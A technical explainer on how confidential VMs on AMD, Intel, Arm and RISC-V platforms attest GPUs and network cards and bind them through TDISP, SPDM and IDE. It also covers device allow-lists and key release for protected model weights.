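# Restricting which accelerators and network endpoints a confidential VM can attach to

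## Confidential VMs, assigned devices and who decides

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory and processor state the hardware protects from the server's own software, including the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several tenants. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read and change everything those tenants compute. AMD builds this protection into its server processors as SEV-SNP, and Intel and Arm have counterparts called TDX and CCA.

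Securing the processor and its memory does little to protect a workload that runs on GPUs and exchanges data with other machines, because GPUs and network cards lie outside the protected area. Whoever runs the server decides which of these devices to install and assign to a VM. Several parties therefore influence which devices and network peers a confidential VM can use, and "restricting" them means something different for each party.

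### The host operator as adversary

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version works. A small security processor on the chip generates a separate encryption key for each VM. The memory controller uses that key to encrypt data leaving the chip for main memory, and the hypervisor never holds the key. When the VM pauses, the hardware also encrypts the VM's registers.

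With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still replace a page of memory with an older copy. To prevent this, the hardware keeps a table of which VM owns each physical page and the page's address in that VM. The processor checks the table when the VM accesses a private page, so the VM either reads what it last wrote or receives an error.

The design requires the hardware to protect the VM's secrets even from a malicious host operator, the party that runs the server and its hypervisor. According to Asad and colleagues, the hypervisor may try to read and write any host memory, rearrange the VM's address mappings, inject interrupts, pause or copy the VM at will, and control every device that appears to be attached to the VM.

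The host does not have to keep a confidential VM running. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, leave denial of service outside the threat model because the host keeps full control of processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can deny any of them at any moment. This exclusion matters for devices because a host operator can keep a GPU from a confidential VM without cryptography, by not providing it.

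The tenant still has to trust the chip maker's silicon, firmware and key management. It also has to trust the company that houses the server not to attack the chip with probes or voltage glitches. In most clouds that company is also the host operator, so the tenant trusts it with the physical hardware but not with the hypervisor. Side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses, and bugs in the tenant's own software also remain risks.

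A trusted intermediary sits between the VM and the host operator's software and enforces the rules. Reshetova and Bilbao call it a security manager and note that some designs build it in hardware, others purely in software. We use "trusted layer" for all of these.

### How a device reaches memory

The software inside a VM, called the "guest", divides the VM's memory into private pages, which the hardware encrypts with the VM's key, and shared pages, which the host can read. On AMD processors, the guest uses one bit to mark each page as private or shared, and the hypervisor cannot override this setting. The guest uses shared pages for any data it passes out of the VM, including data for devices.

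A processor and a device communicate in two ways. In memory-mapped I/O, the device's control registers appear at certain memory addresses, so a driver can start a transfer or change a setting by writing to those addresses as if they were ordinary memory. For bulk data, the device uses direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing the machine's memory itself without occupying the processor.

Hypervisors often emulate devices, for example by giving each VM a simulated network card and relaying its traffic to the real one. Under direct assignment, the hypervisor gives the VM control of the physical device. Many cards can also be split into several "virtual functions", each with its own registers and queues, which the host can assign to different VMs. The host's driver keeps the card's "physical function" and uses it to create and configure the virtual functions.

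Servers contain an IOMMU because a device with DMA could otherwise write anywhere in memory. This hardware unit translates each address a device uses and checks whether the device may access it. On SEV-SNP machines, the IOMMU uses the same ownership table as the processor to block device access to private pages and allow access to shared ones. Without that check, Asad and colleagues explain, the hypervisor could program a device to read or overwrite a private page.

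Direct assignment does not by itself bring a device inside the protected area. AMD (2023), in its white paper on trusted devices, explains that SEV-SNP treats every device access as if it came from host software. A VM can have full control of a physical network card and still have to exchange data with it through a bounce buffer in shared memory.

For example, suppose a program in a confidential VM sends a short message over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

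1. The TLS library encrypts the message in private memory, and the network driver requests a DMA mapping for the resulting packet.
2. In an ordinary VM the operating system could map the packet where it lies. In a confidential VM a kernel-wide setting diverts the request to a special allocator, which reserves space in a pool of shared memory. That space is the bounce buffer.
3. The processor copies the packet from private memory into the bounce buffer. The copy no longer has the VM's memory encryption, but it keeps the TLS encryption.
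4. The driver gives the card the address of the bounce buffer. The card fetches the packet by DMA, the IOMMU permits the access because the page is shared, and the packet goes out.
5. The driver releases the mapping, and the allocator frees the space.

An incoming packet takes the reverse route. The card writes it into a bounce buffer, the processor copies it into private memory, and the TLS library checks and decrypts it there. The host operator can read or alter the buffer at any time, but the payload is encrypted and TLS detects changes to it. The operator can still see packet sizes, timing and network addresses.

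According to *DMA and swiotlb* in the Linux kernel documentation, the extra copy takes processor time, and a confidential VM sets aside about 6% of its memory for the pool, up to 1 GiB. That can be far too much for one workload and too little for another. A single buffer also cannot exceed 256 KiB. The advantage is that existing device drivers work unmodified.

This arrangement suits a network card, which only has to deliver the data, but a GPU has to compute on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases because code and data must end up as plaintext in the GPU's own memory, so protection has to extend to the GPU and the link to it. Software encryption between two endpoints cannot do this unless the GPU is one of the endpoints. This is why there is interest in TDISP, an industry standard under which a device proves its identity, locks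 its configuration and then gains direct access to private memory.

### Attestation

Before anyone entrusts a secret to a confidential VM, they need evidence of what it is running. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture, divides attestation, the process of producing and checking such evidence, among three roles. The attester is the system being checked, and it produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier follows a policy to compare this evidence with expected values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to send a file. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party. One use the RFC lists is a manufacturer's service that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt one, only after the receiving device passes attestation.

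The core of the evidence is a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software loaded at launch. On SEV-SNP the security processor builds it page by page. If D stands for the running fingerprint and H for the hash function SHA-384, then each new page i gives

D(i) = H( D(i−1), H(contents of page i), address, page type, permissions ).

Each step of the measurement includes the previous step's result, so changing one measured byte, or the order or addresses of the pages, changes the final value. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial disk image, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It does not cover software that the VM downloads after booting. A matching measurement identifies the code but does not show that it is any good, so the verifier must know what that code does.

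An attacker could also replay an old report from a time when the machine was in good order. To detect this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable single-use number. The guest places the nonce in a 64-byte field of the report, the security processor signs the report, and the verifier checks that the signed report contains the nonce. This proves that the processor signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues caution that it does not prove when the system collected the facts in the report, which may date from boot.

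Attesting a VM with a GPU requires evidence about both. RFC 9334 covers such cases as composite devices and gives the example of a large router, in which a main slot collects evidence from all the other slots and sends it to the verifier. Similarly, the guest can collect the GPU's evidence and send it along with its own.

The verifier must then decide what counts as acceptable, because a genuine device is not necessarily authorised. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Anyone who writes a device allow-list, the policy that names which devices a confidential VM may admit, faces the same choice. Accepting any authentic GPU of a certain model requires only the manufacturer's certificates, while accepting only sixteen particular GPUs requires a record of their individual identities.

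### Four powers over attachment

The host operator decides whether to offer a device to a VM. It creates the virtual functions, assigns them and can take them back. In AMD's design, the hypervisor may unbind a device at any time without the guest's cooperation, since the guest might have crashed. Gu and colleagues likewise assume that a hostile host can move GPUs between confidential VMs, detach and reattach them, or have someone remove them from the machine. However, the host operator cannot force a VM to give a device access to its private memory.

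The guest decides whether an assigned device may access its private memory. AMD's extension for trusted devices, SEV-TIO, gives the guest the device's certificates, measurements of its firmware and configuration, and a report that shows where the device's registers should appear. The guest examines these while the device's configuration is locked, and the device can't access private memory until the guest approves it. The Linux patch *PCI/TSM* divides the work the same way for AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V processors, with the hypervisor assigning the device and the guest validating it and moving it into its running state. The Linux work is recent. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy was still proposing the AMD code for the step where a guest accepts a device, in a follow-up series also titled *PCI/TSM*.

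The trusted layer enforces the pairing of device and VM. On AMD machines, the security processor records the pairing in a table that the hypervisor cannot write, and the IOMMU checks each DMA request against that table. AMD describes no list of approved devices at this level. The security processor carries out any pairing that the host proposes and the guest accepts, provided the device supports the protocol.

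An outside key holder can refuse to release a secret, such as the decryption key for a model's weights, unless the evidence shows an approved configuration. It does not control the server, so it cannot attach a device or stop a VM from starting. According to AMD's white paper, a guest may also give such a party the narrower role of checking and approving device certificates.

The guest's right of refusal protects the guest very well, since a host operator cannot slip a counterfeit GPU into a VM that checks certificates properly. It is the most developed of these mechanisms, so people who want to restrict a tenant often look to it first, but the tenant normally supplies the guest software, including the code that approves devices. If a model's developer wants a customer to run the model only on certain GPUs, a customer who controls that code can rewrite it to accept any device, and the hardware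 will enforce the customer's choice.

Refusing a device only blocks its access to private memory. The host can still assign the device in the ordinary way, and the guest can still exchange data with it through shared memory. For a network card, the only practical difference may be speed.

A key holder can use the guest's device check to restrict the tenant. The key holder inspects a version of the guest software that refuses unlisted devices, records its measurement, and releases the model's decryption key only to that version. A tenant who alters the check changes the measurement and does not receive the key. This works as long as the check keeps running as written after launch and the tenant needs the key. A tenant who already has an unencrypted copy of the model, or has trained its own, does not need the key.

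A regulator or developer could instead ask the host operator to withhold devices that the VM should not attach to. This requires no new technology but depends on the host operator's good faith. Relying on that good faith is reasonable when the tenant and the host operator are separate companies. When an AI company runs its own data centre, the same company both offers and accepts the device, so any independent check has to come from the trusted layer or an outside key holder.

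### Two meanings of "network endpoint"

A network endpoint can be either the device through which a VM reaches the network (a card or a virtual function of one) or the remote peer, meaning the machine or service it connects to. Restricting which devices a VM can use does little to restrict which peers it can reach, and vice versa.

A confidential VM that strictly checks a network card's certificates and firmware before admitting it can still use the card to contact any address. A VM can also communicate securely with one approved peer over a card it does not trust, provided the software at both ends encrypts the traffic so that the card carries only ciphertext. AMD makes this point to explain why network cards often need no special support, and the bounce-buffer example above was a case of it.

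A card identifies itself with a certificate from its manufacturer, while a peer identifies itself with the key it uses for the encrypted connection. If the peer is itself a confidential VM, attestation can authenticate that key. Asad and colleagues describe the usual technique: the VM places a hash of its TLS public key in the same 64-byte field that can carry a nonce, so that the signed report ties the connection to the measured software. This lets a VM recognise an approved peer, but blocking every other connection requires a separate rule in the guest or on the network path.

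The two meanings are closest in the case of a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processors that can take over storage and computation for the VM. Once the card handles plaintext, encryption between the software endpoints no longer protects all the data the card processes, so the tenant has the same reason to check the card's identity and firmware as it does a GPU's.

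## How a device is bound to a confidential VM

TDISP is an optional part of PCI Express, the standard that connects a processor to its graphics cards, network cards and storage. PCI-SIG, the industry body that maintains the standard, issued TDISP in July 2022, and *PCI/TSM* describes it as a chapter of the current base specification. TDISP builds on two earlier standards, SPDM and IDE. SPDM lets a device prove its identity, report its firmware and agree on encryption keys, and IDE encrypts the traffic between the device and the processor. TDISP adds rules for locking a device's settings, showing them to the guest and starting the device.

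*TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) explains why devices need a common standard but processors do not. Each processor maker can protect memory in its own way because the hypervisor is written for the processor it runs on. A VM may attach to devices from many manufacturers, and neither the VM nor the hypervisor should need special support for each one.

### The trusted components at each end

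On the host, the trusted execution environment (TEE) security manager, or TSM, enforces the rules and runs the protocol. A TEE is a hardware-protected area such as a confidential VM. Each processor maker builds the TSM differently, as the next section explains. The TSM's counterpart inside the device is the device security manager (DSM), which holds the device's keys, responds to the TSM's requests and keeps different tenants' data on the card separate.

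TDISP works with interfaces, each usually one virtual function, so a VM may receive only part of a card. A VM can accept several interfaces, but each interface can serve only one VM at a time. The host's driver still controls the card's physical function, so TDISP requires that the physical function be unable to tamper with the virtual functions' protections, as Solomon notes.

Even so, a VM that accepts a single interface, such as a virtual function, must also trust the DSM of the entire device, as Intel (2023) explains in a guide for device makers. A flaw in the DSM could expose every tenant on the card.

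The TSM and the DSM exchange messages through a mailbox in the card's configuration registers, which the hypervisor controls. The hypervisor copies each message from the TSM into the mailbox and brings back the DSM's reply. Once the TSM and the DSM have set up an encrypted session, the hypervisor can delay or drop a message but cannot read it or change it undetected.

The hypervisor can still ask the TSM for a different message from the one the guest wanted. Intel (2022) describes a remedy in a paper on software support for its TDX processors. The guest tells the TSM what it intends to send before asking the hypervisor to send it. When the hypervisor requests the encrypted message, the TSM compares the request with what the guest said it would send.

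### Identifying the device

The hypervisor begins by asking the TSM to contact the card. Intel (2025), in its architecture specification for TDX Connect (the company's version of the host side of TDISP), gives the order of the SPDM messages:

1. The TSM and the DSM agree on a protocol version, a list of capabilities and a set of cryptographic algorithms.
2. The TSM fetches the device's certificate chain.
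3. The two ends run a key exchange, in which each contributes a secret value and both compute the same session key without ever sending it. The device authenticates itself with the private key that matches its certificate.
4. From then on they encrypt their messages with AES-256-GCM, a cipher that also detects changes.
5. Inside this session the TSM fetches the device's measurements.

In a certificate chain, each key signs the certificate for the next. A manufacturer typically uses its root key to certify an intermediate key, and uses the intermediate key to certify the identity key in each card. A verifier that trusts the root can therefore check a card it has never seen. Some devices also generate a new certificate every time they boot and include the firmware's fingerprint or security version number in it, so new firmware produces a different certificate.

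The measurements are fingerprints of the firmware and of settings that affect security. They are useful only to someone who has the expected values, so Intel's device guide recommends that vendors publish those values. It also recommends that a device report whether its debug mode is on, since a debugger could expose data inside the device.

The device signs its measurements even though the SPDM session already protects them in transit. Intel's specification explains that a small, well-protected part of the device may take the measurements and hold the signing key, while larger and more exposed firmware manages the session. Without a signature, that firmware could forge the measurements. The signature also covers the version and algorithms that the two ends negotiated, so a verifier can check whether someone pushed them towards a weak choice.

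Normally, the host side authenticates the card without having to authenticate itself in return. SPDM has an option for mutual authentication, but TDX Connect did not support it when Intel wrote its device guide. The guide suggests that a device could instead authenticate the processor, the TSM and the VM in a second phase. A manufacturer that wanted its cards to refuse to serve unapproved VMs would have to design a method for this beyond the standard exchange.

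### Encrypting the link

PCI Express packets may cross one or more switches between the card and the root port, where the link enters the processor. An attacker could tamper with a switch or insert a probe, so the TSM sets up IDE before any private data moves.

The TSM generates the encryption keys, sends them to the DSM through the SPDM session, and loads matching keys into the root port. In each direction, IDE uses one key for PCI Express requests that need no reply, another for requests that need one, and a third for replies. The two ends can later load a second set of keys and switch to it without interrupting traffic. Both receivers switch before either transmitter does.

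IDE comes in two forms. A link stream protects traffic between two directly connected ports. A selective stream protects traffic between the root port and the device, through any switches between them, and only those two endpoints hold its keys. TDISP generally uses selective streams, so a switch forwards packets that it cannot decrypt. A malicious switch can copy the ciphertext, but the receiver detects any changed or replayed packet.

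A switch needs to read the routing information in a packet's header, so it stays in plaintext. An observer can still learn which addresses a device uses and how much data it moves. PCI Express 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header for this reason, but Intel's device guide lists it as unsupported on TDX Connect hosts. A later section covers weaknesses that researchers have found in IDE.

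Encryption alone does not separate trusted from untrusted traffic, because the hypervisor may share the same encrypted stream for its own dealings with the card. IDE therefore adds a marker, the T bit, to each packet. T = 1 means that the packet comes from a trusted environment, and IDE protects the bit along with the rest of the packet. When the TSM locks an interface, it also binds it to one particular stream. For an access to the interface's protected registers, the device then applies this rule:

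accept only if state = run, T = 1, stream = the bound stream, and address lies within the stream's permitted range.

In the other direction, a running interface sends its DMA requests over the bound stream with T = 1, and the processor's IOMMU lets only such requests reach private memory. The T bit marks only where a packet came from. A device has no way to distinguish private host addresses from shared ones, so the IOMMU has to check the destination.

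This protection does not cover configuration requests or ordinary interrupts. The hypervisor can always read and write a card's configuration registers, because the standard does not require those requests to be secure. A device can send ordinary interrupts unprotected in any state, and protected interrupts are optional, so a guest should treat an interrupt as a hint that something may have happened. The configuration registers are a bigger problem, since the hypervisor could use them to change how the card behaves after the guest has inspected it. The TDISP states exist largely to prevent such changes.

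### The four states

The DSM keeps a separate state for each interface.

| State | What the interface can do | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host may configure it freely. It may serve an ordinary VM but has no access to private memory. | Locked, on a lock request |
| Locked | Its security settings are fixed so that the guest can inspect them. It performs no DMA. | Run, on a start request; unlocked, on a stop request; error, on a violation |
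| Run | It exchanges data with the VM's private memory. The settings remain fixed. | Unlocked, on a stop request; error, on a violation |
| Error | It refuses access to its protected registers, performs no DMA and must not reveal the VM's data. | Unlocked, on a stop request or by itself once it has erased the VM's data |

An interface cannot move directly from unlocked or error to run. A failed interface must lose its data, return to unlocked and go through inspection again. A conventional reset of the whole card clears its keys and all guest data, then returns every interface to unlocked.

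The pause in the locked state lets the guest refuse the device. In November 2023 Kardashevskiy, the AMD developer, described a draft for Linux without this pause, in which a single "bind" command from the host took the interface through locked and into run. A developer working on the RISC-V version replied in *Re: TDISP enablement* that binding should stop at locked, and that the interface should start only once the VM had approved the device.

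Intel's device guide collects the events that force a locked or running interface into the error state:

- someone changes a locked setting, such as the base address registers that determine where the card's registers appear in memory;
- someone changes the identifier that the card attaches to its DMA requests;
- the host resets that particular function;
- the encrypted stream fails, for instance because a packet does not pass its integrity check;
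- the SPDM session ends;
- the device receives corrupted data that it cannot recover, or a request of its own fails or goes unanswered after retries.

Manufacturers can add their own conditions. The DSM must monitor all of these, and nothing on the host can do this for it. Intel explains that its TSM does not have up-to-date information about an interface's state, because the device may change it at any moment.

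The device sends no alarm when it enters the error state. The standard requires only that it stop at once, because a hostile host could block or delay an alarm, and the guest might already have used bad data by the time one arrived. The guest usually detects the error when it reads a register and gets a value in which every bit is 1. It can then request the device's state through the protected channel. The device guide advises manufacturers to design registers so that all ones is never a valid value.

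Data centre operators want to update device firmware without interrupting tenants, but an update replaces the code that the guest inspected. The lock request contains a flag that forbids updates while an interface is locked or running. If the flag is off, the device may accept new firmware while keeping the session, the encrypted link and the interface active. Under Intel's guide, manufacturers decide whether a device supports such live updates. The interface report includes the flag's setting, so a guest can require it to be on. A guest that permits updates should fetch the measurements again afterwards and can ask the hypervisor to stop the interface if the new firmware is unacceptable.

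### What the guest inspects

While the interface is locked, the guest examines the certificate chain, the measurements and the interface report. The first two describe the whole card, and the report describes the specific interface offered to the guest.

The interface report lists each range of the interface's registers and whether the device protects it. It also states whether the device permits firmware updates and which optional PCI Express features are active, such as caching address translations on the card. The guest uses the list of ranges to check how the hypervisor mapped the registers into the VM. AMD points out that a hypervisor could map them in the wrong order, leave gaps between them or substitute another device's registers. The guest should also avoid putting secrets in any range the report marks as unprotected.

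Intel's 2022 paper reduces the guest's task to four questions:

- Are the card's identity and measurements acceptable?
- Did the TSM open its session with the same card whose identity the guest has seen?
- Did the TSM itself set all the keys for the encrypted link?
- Has the hypervisor configured the interface and mapped its registers as expected?

The TSM can confirm the session and the keys because it set them up. The guest checks the mappings against the interface report. Only the decision about whether the card is acceptable requires judgement from outside the protocol.

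### Example: a virtual function of a network card

Suppose a hostile host offers a confidential VM one virtual function of a network card. The sequence below follows Intel's design where the details differ between processor makers.

1. The host's driver creates the virtual function and sets the addresses for its registers. The hypervisor may first assign it to the VM in the unlocked state, which lets the guest discover that the card supports TDISP and ask for a protected binding. The hypervisor could present a fake card here. It would gain little, because the guest still treats the card as untrusted and sends it only data that the host may see.

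2. The hypervisor asks the TSM to open an SPDM session. Suppose it has swapped the card for an imitation that presents a real card's certificates. Certificates are public, so copying them is easy, but the imitation does not have the private key and cannot complete the key exchange. It could relay the messages to a real card somewhere else. In that case the real card would hold the session key and the imitation would see only ciphertext. A genuine card of a different model would pass this step, and the guest would have to reject it later on the evidence.

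3. The TSM sets the keys for the encrypted link. The hypervisor might try to load keys of its own by opening another SPDM session with the card. The card must then discard all the existing keys for that stream and treat the stream as insecure. TDISP also requires the same session for the link keys and for managing the interface, so the hypervisor cannot attach its own link to a session that the TSM opened. If someone pulls out the card at this point and inserts another, the new one has neither the session key nor the link keys.

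4. The hypervisor asks the TSM to lock the virtual function. It may have chosen bad settings beforehand, and locking preserves them, but those that matter to the guest should show up in the evidence. If it changes a locked setting after the guest has looked, the card enters the error state and the guest never gets a running interface with the altered settings.

5. The hypervisor hands the guest the certificates, the measurements and the interface report. It might substitute the papers of an approved card, or an old set from before someone installed vulnerable firmware. To catch this, the TSM has kept a SHA-384 fingerprint of the evidence it received. The guest computes the fingerprint of what the hypervisor delivered and submits it, and the TSM rejects a mismatch.

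A match does not show that the evidence is recent. The TSM collects the certificates and measurements when it opens the session, and the hypervisor can store them and give the same copy to many VMs over a long period. A guest that needs current measurements sends a nonce, and the card signs the nonce together with new measurements.

6. The hypervisor maps the card's registers into the VM and prepares the tables that will allow DMA. Here it might move the registers. If it exchanged two pages, for example, the guest could write the address of a packet buffer to what it takes for the transmit queue and instead change some unrelated setting. The guest compares the mappings with the interface report before accepting them. Until it does, the TSM holds both the register mappings and the DMA mappings as "pending", and neither gives access to anything private.

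7. The guest accepts the card and asks for it to start. The hypervisor can refuse to pass on the request, which leaves the VM without a network card but reveals nothing. If the request gets through, the TSM confirms that the guest has approved, and the virtual function enters the run state. The card can now put incoming packets straight into private memory without a bounce buffer.

The hypervisor can still try to interfere. Resetting the function or moving its registers causes an error, as does altering packets on the link, which breaks the stream. The hypervisor could also remove a page of memory while the card is writing to it. The card would not detect the failure, because PCI Express sends no reply to a write, and the guest might then read old data as if it had just arrived. Intel's TSM therefore has to keep those pages in place for as long as the interface runs.

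8. Eventually the guest asks the hypervisor to take the card away. The hypervisor could report that it has done so and leave the card attached. If the guest then reused the old packet buffers for something else, the card could still read or overwrite them. Intel's specification tells the guest not to take the hypervisor's word for it and to check with the TSM that the interface has really stopped. Before the virtual function goes to another VM, the card must erase everything that belonged to this one.

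For most of these checks, a failure means the VM loses the device but its secrets stay protected. This fits the protocol, which does not try to prevent denial of service.

The TSM checks that the evidence is unaltered but leaves the guest to examine most of its contents. Intel's TSM rejects interfaces with features it cannot handle securely. It also rejects devices that support addresses of fewer than 52 bits, since a device that cut off the top of an address could confuse two locations. It ignores the firmware-update flag and passes on the list of register ranges without interpreting it. A guest that computed the fingerprint in step 5 without examining the evidence would complete the procedure whatever firmware the card was running.

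### Which devices to accept

The protocol gives the guest reliable evidence about a device and a secure way to accept or refuse it, but it does not define which devices are acceptable. Intel's guide treats the attestation policy as out of scope and gives, as an example, a policy that requires a certificate from a trusted root and measurements that match the vendor's latest reference values.

That policy would admit many cards that a particular tenant or regulator might want to exclude. A certificate chain shows who made a card, but not who owns it, where it is or what is plugged into its other side. Two cards of the same model with the same firmware and settings can report identical measurements, so an allow-list of particular cards must use their identity keys. To restrict a VM to a class of cards, someone has to choose the allowed manufacturers, models and firmware versions and update the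 list as vendors release patches.

A mistake in that policy also does more damage with TDISP than without it. A card that the guest does not trust can reach only shared memory, which the host can already read. Once the guest accepts a card, it can access private memory, and the link encryption protects its traffic even if the card is malicious.

Someone also has to decide where the check runs. The RISC-V developer who commented on Kardashevskiy's draft proposed that the guest's kernel pass the measurements to an ordinary program in the VM rather than judge them itself. That program would consult an outside relying party and return the result before the kernel admitted the device. In October 2025, *PCI/TSM* still listed device attestation among the later phases of the Linux work, after link encryption, the guest's commands for locking and accepting a device, and the host's setup for private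 memory access.

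## The trusted layer that enforces the binding on the host

TDISP works only if the hypervisor cannot tamper with the TSM, the component that runs the protocol on the host. AMD implements the TSM as firmware on a separate processor inside the chip. Intel and Arm implement it as software on the main processor, in a mode the hypervisor cannot enter.

Neither AMD's nor Intel's version keeps a list of permitted devices, so the guest software or another trusted layer has to enforce any such list. That layer could be a paravisor, which is privileged software inside the VM's protection, or a trusted hypervisor beneath the VM.

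### AMD's security processor

AMD's TSM runs on the same security processor that generates the VMs' memory keys. Asad and colleagues describe this processor as a small Arm core that starts before the main cores and takes no part in ordinary execution. The processor sets the rules for each device, and the IOMMU applies them to every DMA request.

AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025), still a technical preview, lets both the host's software and the guest instruct the firmware. The host's software sends commands, for instance to connect to a card or bind an interface to a VM. The guest sends encrypted messages to inspect the interface and grant it access. The hypervisor delivers these messages but cannot read them.

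The host can also switch the whole feature off when it initialises the platform. The firmware then reserves all device-register pages for the hypervisor, so no confidential VM on that machine can gain private access to any device.

The IOMMU handles each device according to two tables. The hypervisor writes the ordinary device table, which points to the address translations for each device. Only the security processor can write the secure device table, which records which VM owns each interface and whether that VM has granted access to its private memory.

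Suppose a network card has received a packet and wants to write it to a private page of its VM:

1. The card sends the write over the encrypted link with T = 1, the marker for trusted traffic. The request carries the card's requester ID, which identifies the interface, and the page's address as the guest sees it. The root port decrypts the request and checks that nobody has altered it.
2. The IOMMU uses the requester ID to find the interface's entry in the secure device table. If the guest has not marked the entry as valid, the IOMMU refuses any access to private memory.
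3. The IOMMU translates the guest's address into a physical address. It uses the hypervisor's page tables, so a hostile hypervisor could send the request to the wrong page.
4. The IOMMU looks up the physical page in the page-ownership table and treats the request as if it came from the VM named in the secure device table. If the page belongs to someone else, or sits at a different address in the VM, the check fails.
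5. If the check succeeds, the memory controller encrypts the packet with the VM's key and stores it.

AMD therefore leaves address translation to the hypervisor and checks the result. If a check fails, the root complex, which connects the processor to a group of PCI Express ports, blocks all further traffic between that VM and the devices behind it. The guest's writes to device registers then have no effect, and its reads return all 1s. To recover, the host must unbind all the VM's interfaces on that root complex, clear the block and bind them again. A hostile host could cause this fault on purpose, but that would only deny the VM its devices.

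The guest's own accesses to the card need a separate check. For each range of registers, the firmware checks, at the guest's request, that the interface belongs to this VM, that the range appears in the interface report and that the hypervisor has mapped the expected pages. The firmware then associates the range with the interface so that accesses use the right encrypted stream.

In AMD's 2023 white paper, the interface stays in the locked state until the guest trusts it. The 2025 specification describes a single bind command that takes the interface through locked and into run, so the card may be running before the guest has inspected it. The guest is still protected because the IOMMU blocks access to private memory until the guest grants it, and the card's security settings remain fixed in the run state.

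With this order, the hypervisor could unbind an approved card after the guest inspects it, then bind another before the guest grants access. To prevent this, the firmware requires the guest to request information about the interface before sending the grant. The reply contains hashes of the card's certificates, measurements and interface report. It also shows whether the host fetched the measurements after binding the interface, so the guest can reject older ones.

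AMD's firmware receives the card's measurements through a protected session, so it does not request a signature over them, whereas Intel's TSM does. An outside verifier therefore has no signature from the card to check and must rely on the security processor.

### Evidence that a card belongs to a VM

The security processor can sign a separate report for such a verifier. According to AMD, the report contains hashes of the card's certificate, measurements and interface report, along with an identifier from the VM's attestation report. The firmware signs it with the same kind of key it uses for the VM's attestation report. The verifier can then match the card to the VM without relying on what the guest reports.

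The report is useful for enforcing a device allow-list, but the host's request has no field for a nonce, so a verifier could receive an old report after the binding it describes has ended. The report shows that the interface is bound to the VM, but not that the guest has given the interface access to private memory.

Each report also covers only one interface. A verifier with reports for eight approved GPUs cannot conclude that the VM has no ninth device. To rule one out, the verifier must rely on measured software that refuses any other device.

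### Intel's TDX module

The TDX module is software that Intel writes and the host loads. The processor keeps it in protected memory and runs it in a special mode. Before the module enables trusted devices on a group of ports, it checks that the platform routes addresses consistently, then locks that configuration. From then on, only the module can write the security-relevant registers for the IOMMU and the encrypted links.

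Intel's 2023 architecture document describes a different approach to address translation from AMD's. The module maintains the translation tables for trusted DMA, and the hypervisor maintains another set for ordinary DMA. The IOMMU finds the trusted tables through a separate register that only the module can change.

When the network card sends a request to an Intel machine, the root port decrypts it and checks that its requester ID belongs to the stream it arrived on. This stops one card from posing as another. If the request has T = 1, the IOMMU uses the trusted tables, which lead to the same page tables that the processor uses for the VM's private memory. Each page therefore maps to the same location for the card and the VM. Another check in the chip allows access to private memory only when T = 1.

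The module also prevents the hypervisor from exploiting old translations. The processor and the IOMMU cache recent translations, which could let a card reach a page after the VM has given it up. When a mapping changes, the module makes sure the cached translations are cleared before anyone reuses the page.

The host and the guest can each make only certain requests. The host may ask the module to lock or stop a device interface, or to report its state. The guest may ask for the interface report or the state, and only the guest may authorise the start. The hypervisor still carries the messages to the card, so under the draft interface that Intel (2026) published in February, the guest confirms the device interface's state with the module after each lock, start and removal.

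In the same draft, the module's hash check does not cover firmware that the card updates after the first inspection. The guest can collect new measurements, but the module does not recalculate its hash, so the guest has to verify the card's signatures itself and make sure that the underlying device certificate has not changed.

### Who negotiates with the card on Intel machines

The module cannot be interrupted while it runs, so Intel did not want it to perform the slow public-key calculations that open an SPDM session. In the 2023 design, a small confidential VM called the TEE-IO provisioning agent does these calculations, negotiates with the card, and passes the session keys to the module. The module holds the expected hash of the agent's configuration and rejects keys from any other VM.

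Every VM that uses TDX Connect therefore depends on the agent. The agent does not appear separately in the VM's attestation evidence, so a verifier who accepts the module also accepts the agent.

Intel may be moving away from this arrangement. The March 2026 Linux patches in *PCI/TSM* rely on new extensions to the module, which can run long operations and pause for interrupts. The host uses these extensions to open SPDM sessions and set up encrypted links. That would remove the original reason for a separate agent, but the patches do not mention a replacement.

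### Limits on accepted devices

On both AMD and Intel processors, a card that the guest accepts gets broad access to the guest's memory. Ideally, the guest would control its own page tables for a network card and expose only its packet buffers. AMD planned for this in its white paper, but the 2025 preview does not yet support it, and Intel leaves it out of the first generation.

AMD SEV-SNP lets the guest limit a card's memory access by privilege level. A VM can have several levels, each with its own permissions for every page. The guest chooses a level for the card, and the IOMMU applies that level's permissions to the card's requests.

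Intel's first generation also has practical restrictions. A group of 16 PCI Express lanes supports at most four encrypted streams, and ports with only one or two lanes cannot use TDX Connect. One stream can serve all the interfaces on a card, so this limits the number of cards rather than VMs. Two devices can exchange trusted data directly only if the same VM has accepted both, and the traffic must pass through the processor. The host must remove trusted devices before moving a running VM to another machine.

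### Arm and RISC-V

Arm's confidential VMs are called realms. They are protected by the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a small layer of software that runs with a hypervisor's privileges in a part of the processor reserved for realms. The ordinary hypervisor sends the RMM requests to create realms and map their memory, but cannot change the realms' page tables itself.

Firmware more privileged than the RMM controls a separate hardware table that records whether each physical page belongs to the realms, the ordinary system or another protected area. Arm's IOMMU checks this table when a device accesses memory. On chips with the device-assignment extension, the IOMMU also has a separate set of translation tables for realms. The RMM programs those translation tables and acts as the TSM. This design is closer to Intel's than to AMD's because trusted software manages the translations itself.

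Arm publishes the RMM's specification, and companies that build Arm platforms can supply their own implementation. A verifier therefore must check whether the chip is genuine and which RMM the machine is running. The platform's attestation evidence includes measurements of the RMM firmware.

RISC-V's counterpart, the Confidential VM Extension (CoVE), also runs a software TSM in a protected part of the processor. A hardware table tracks which memory is confidential. An extension called CoVE-IO adds support for TDISP devices.

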